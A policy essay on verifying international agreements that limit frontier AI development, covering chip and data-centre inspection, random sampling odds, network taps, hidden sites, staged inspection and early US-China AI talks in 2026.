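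Most proposals concentrate on chips because they are the easiest part of AI to find. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, argues that advanced models need huge amounts of computing, and that the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Inspectors could sample the data centres, the chips inside them, or the records of what those chips have computed.

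### Visiting the sites

In the simplest procedure, a state declares its data centres and inspectors visit them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have the inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would also have them match each chip's identifier to the declared inventory, confirm that the site's total computing power is below the agreed limit, and examine records of large training runs.

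*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods of controlling AI hardware and classed physical inspection as deployable now. The main drawbacks of physical inspection are that it takes a lot of labour and that inspectors see nothing between visits.

Inspectors may be able to visit all of the largest sites instead of sampling them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. If there are 1,000 and a team spends a week at each, 20 teams could visit them all in a year. The estimate probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, but it included many that do little AI work.

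Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. There is little experience to show how well these would work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but that no member has ever done so.

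*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would move the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities and require monitoring of any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to find, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

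### Checking 300 chips

Shavit (2023) worked out an early plan for sampling chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally copy the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the chip's memory to a log. Inspectors would choose chips at random and examine their logs, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. The developer would then have to prove which training run had produced the weights and that the run had obeyed the rules. Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a large unlisted stock.

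The logs matter because a chip can switch tasks in seconds. If inspectors could see only what a chip was doing when they arrived, a state could pause a forbidden run the day before. Nobody has yet developed a secure and efficient way for developers to prove how they trained a model, a problem Shavit left for future work. Chips sold before tracking began would also be a problem.

If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are being used in breach of the rules, checking 300 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance that all 300 are compliant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The size of the site hardly affects this result, even though 300 is 3 per cent of the chips at a site with 10,000 and 0.3 per cent at a site with 100,000.

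Sampling chips is far more effective than sampling zones because sampling works well when violations are widespread. A large training run has to use thousands of chips, whereas a state can put all its illegal missiles in one zone.

A smaller violation takes more checks to find. The number needed for 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the share of chips in violation. It is 29 if the share is 10 per cent and almost 3,000 if the share is 0.1 per cent.

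With Shavit's logs, the chance of finding a run depends on its share of the site's chip-hours. A run that uses 10 per cent of the chips for 10 per cent of the year takes up 1 per cent of the chip-hours, and inspectors who read one randomly timed log entry from each of 300 chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of a year's chip-hours is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take up 0.08 per cent. Inspectors would have a 21 per cent chance of finding it with 300 entries and would need about 3,800 to reach 95 per cent.

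Inspectors also have to choose each chip separately. An AI server often holds eight chips, so opening 38 servers and reading all 304 chips would be quicker. But if the state has filled whole servers with forbidden work, inspectors get only 38 chances to find it instead of 304, and the probability of detection falls to 32 per cent.

### Fake servers and missing chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chip inspections could work under American export controls. The company would first submit its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks, shipping logs and the names of the staff who would accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the total with official records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but too costly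 and intrusive for anything except high-risk exports.

In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. To deceive inspectors, the men allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

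The calculation for 300 chips assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they only read stickers, they can check 300 replicas and find nothing wrong. If they recognise half the violations, their chance of detecting a violation in the original example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment works, look for tampering with labels and verify the identity of everyone they meet.

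They also suggest asking an owner, at short notice, to send back particular chips, a method that nobody yet uses for export controls. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register have disappeared, 300 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one, and the owner cannot substitute a sticker for the chip. This would work well for detecting chips that someone had sold on, but it would not reveal what the remaining chips were being used for.

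Chips can also show where they are by answering messages from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This would be much cheaper than sending inspectors, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

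### Checking records of computations

Inspectors could also sample the work instead of the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes the following procedure:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the traffic to and from the AI servers.
2. The taps compute a hash of each record. The other state receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
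3. The other state later picks some of the records at random, and the owner loads them into an isolated computer at the site.
4. That computer checks the records against the hashes, repeats the work to see whether the results match, and reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was a permitted one.

The owner commits to the records before knowing which ones the other side will choose, as with a sealed list of North Korean nuclear sites. Inspectors could therefore ask about events from months earlier. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centres and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

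Cankaya expects millions of computing jobs to need screening every day. Random sampling makes this manageable because inspectors need to catch a state only once to expose its cheating. If a site runs a million jobs a day, one of them forbidden, and inspectors check 3,000 each day, they have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the forbidden job on any one day but a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one over a year.

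Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An honest record may fail to match because of a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. If this happened to one honest record in 10,000, checking 3,000 a day would produce about two false alarms a week. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement could collapse if they treated every mismatch as cheating, and a cheater could blame a malfunction if they excused every one.

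This procedure would not find work that bypassed the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. Baker and colleagues would also use sensors such as power meters to estimate a site's total computing and compare it with the declared work. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of the total, little computing would be left over for a secret training run.

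Power is less useful for identifying a particular job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this problem with measurements of the electric current in an NVIDIA H200 chip, and a related data set includes training hidden in work that the operator declared as customer service. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power, network and processor data, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

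The table gives Ansari's ratings for several of these methods.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites in person | Deployable now | Labour-intensive, with no view between visits |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Deployable if the owner cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | An owner might build equipment to fake a location |
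| Proving which training run produced a model | Needs research | No proven, efficient protocol |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research | Up to four years to develop and four more to become widespread |

Ansari's main worry is that the methods a treaty most needs are the least ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, and concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make much more progress, and several of these methods exist only as designs. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on visits, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

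### Zones and data centres

No AI proposal appears to cite zonal inspection or Sohn. Writers on AI verification take their precedents mainly from later nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspection of civilian nuclear plants. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines Cold War inspection disputes, but its main example is the nuclear test ban. The comparison with the 1962 scheme therefore appears to be new, and these writers have not endorsed it.

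Zones limited inspection of a country that was too large to search and whose government wanted to hide its missile sites. These reasons apply only weakly to the largest data centres, because there are few enough for inspectors to visit them all and a rival can already see most of them from above. All the declared data centres could therefore open to inspectors at the start of an agreement, and inspectors would check a sample of the chips and records inside each one.

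Sohn's division of roles would still be useful in AI data centres. The owner would list the chips and seal the records, and the other side would choose which chips and records to examine. Because the owner wouldn't know where the inspectors would look, it would have to keep everything in order.

Inspectors could also independently estimate the total number of AI chips, which they could not have done for missiles in 1962, because only a few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

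Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining chips but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that held only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for the largest facilities.

### Sealing a network

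The Inspection Study Group worried that trucks would carry missiles out of a zone before inspectors could seal it. Chips are harder to move, because workers would need a long time to remove 10,000 of them from their racks and a suitable building to reinstall them in. But a state can leave the chips behind, send the model to another data centre and continue the training there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in under three minutes.

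Putting guards on the roads around a data centre would therefore achieve little. Inspectors also could not stop outgoing network traffic for a few hours, as the study group had hoped to do with trucks, without shutting down services customers were using. They would need to install network taps before choosing what to inspect.

Guarding every boundary in advance may be more practical for data centres than it was for zones, because a device can monitor a cable without a team. Taps could be installed on the cables at every declared site from the first day, so that moving a job between declared sites would leave a record at both. People could still carry a model out on a storage drive, so Cankaya's plan calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves.

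Network taps also help detect brief violations, which zonal inspection handled badly. If the taps work and the owner has to keep the records, inspectors can still discover a month-long training run years later.

### Small and secret sites

These methods work only at sites inspectors know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, because they have large cooling systems that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found all those in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

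Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think others can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state tries to hide them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, which would break the limits in two of the four proposals that set one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state might hide such a site in the sea, and whether heat, noise or cameras would reveal it.

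Random inspection is very unlikely to find a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, roughly enough for 100 H100s. Checking 300 chips at a declared site would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, but if a single secret site could be in any of 30,000 buildings, inspecting 300 of them would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a similar amount of electricity, so the real chance could be much lower.

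A state could also divide a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out one large run. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, though the largest models are far bigger.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site harder to notice but gives investigators more chances to find one. If a state uses 20 secret sites and each has a 5 per cent risk of discovery, investigators have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. Each site also needs staff, electricity and a network connection. A single well-hidden site could be safer, just as a state hiding missiles did best to put them all in one zone.

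Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, hidden sites can use only chips that their owners acquired earlier or smuggled out. Chip tracking is the best answer to the hidden-zone problem, and the missile inspectors had no equivalent, but it requires access to all the factories, including those in the states under inspection.

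Tracking large numbers of chips would not stop all research. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method for reliably finding all such small clusters. He puts whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover secret projects. The American financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

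### Secrets inside a data centre

The Soviet Union's fear that inspectors would locate its missiles partly applies to data centres. Inspectors could learn which buildings did military work and where the power supply was vulnerable, although a list of the largest data centres would reveal little, since their addresses are mostly known. The superintelligence treaty does not require data centres to be far from cities, partly because its drafters thought it would usually be possible to shut one down after a violation "without much collateral damage". A government could reasonably take this to mean that its declared sites might become targets.

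Theft of the models is a greater risk. A compromised monitoring device might copy an entire AI model, whereas an inspector who saw a Soviet missile could only report its position. The model's owner would then have lost its advantage even if the treaty lasted. Daley adds that more routine information would also be valuable, such as how quickly a state could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks were and how a laboratory organised its training.

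Cankaya's design tries to protect each side from the other. The owner's data never leaves the site, and the owner receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check for stolen information. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. These precautions are sensible but complicated, and a government with a valuable lead might not want to be the first to test them.

Sampling reduces the exposure without removing it. If inspectors examine 300 chips out of 100,000, they see 0.3 per cent of the hardware, and in a large training run each chip usually holds only part of the model. But they could learn more by combining many small disclosures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity figures. Daley argues that this can become a cycle in which a state releases less information because it fears spying, and its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying and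 demands more access.

### A staged version

Inspectors could physically visit all data centres at once, but opening them in stages could still help limit this exposure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends first building an incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly if they later have the political will. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes a gradual plan, in which companies would first notify governments of large training runs and later accept usage reports, audits and inspections.

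Suppose a state declares 100 large data centres. All of them install taps on the first day and send sealed records to the state's rival, but inspectors can ask to check the records only at sites that are open. The rival chooses which sites to open at each step, and opened sites stay open.

| Step | Limit on AI development | Sites open | Chance of exposing a forbidden run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
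| 1 | States announce large training runs in advance | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | States keep training runs below an agreed size | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | States stop training more powerful models | 100 | 100% |

The figures in the last column hold if the rival chooses at random and inspectors always find a forbidden run in an open site. They equal the coverage, as they did for missiles hidden in one zone. But the sealed records could still expose a state that cheated in a closed site during step 1 if that site were opened in step 3. This improves on the 1962 scheme and might deter a government that expected the treaty to last.

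It would fail if the state cared only about getting the model first. By step 3, the state could have finished training, copied the model to a secret site and gained whatever advantage it wanted. Daley makes a similar point about any system that detects a violation only after training is over. Inspectors could reduce the delay by opening more sites in step 1, but this would expose more secrets before the limits were very strict.

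Secret sites would be a bigger problem as the limits tightened. In the missile case, a hidden stock became more valuable as the rival's force shrank. With AI, researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, so a cluster that was too small to matter in step 1 could be large enough to break the agreement by step 3. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes finding hidden capacity the part of verification most likely to become impossible.

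A government could also object to the taps, because they would be in all 100 data centres before the agreement had restricted any training. Moscow would have called this control without disarmament. The sealed records would disclose very little, but the government would have to trust that the seal was secure. It might also want to exempt its military data centres, which would ruin the scheme because those sites would be the obvious place for a forbidden run.

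### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has announced talks on inspection. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the governments held their first AI dialogue that month even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

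A few days later the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that in October officials were discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the results of the coming summit in Shenzhen.

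The dialogue and the emergency channel were still the main subjects of *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a discussion held on 23 November by the American think tank Brookings. Such a channel carries only what a government decides to report, so it needs no inspectors and does not verify anything.

Daley considers an agreement in which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. This might be the smallest step towards inspection. Both countries could continue developing AI but would be less likely to surprise each other. Daley thinks the agreement is most plausible if neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. A government that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to warn the other.

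Even then, the two governments would have to agree on how much inspection was enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a nuclear test ban while Washington wanted seven, and that both numbers were political judgements. Although 300 checks give 95 per cent confidence of finding a 1 per cent violation, each government would still have to decide whether to accept a 5 per cent chance of missing it, or a violation too small for the sample to catch.

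For now, American export controls offer more practical experience of checking chips than the talks with China do. The Commerce Department office that enforces them has a small budget and outdated technology, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists. They think the inspection methods could later help to monitor an international agreement. But the United States imposes the controls alone, while a treaty would also require Americans to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

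Some proposals would also have outsiders test the models themselves. Belfield suggests that independent testers could check a model for dangerous abilities, and regulators could use the results to decide whether a company may release it. Testers examining a rival state's model would need to know that it was the one that state was using. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure part of a chip that can confirm which model is there without revealing the model itself, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped government.
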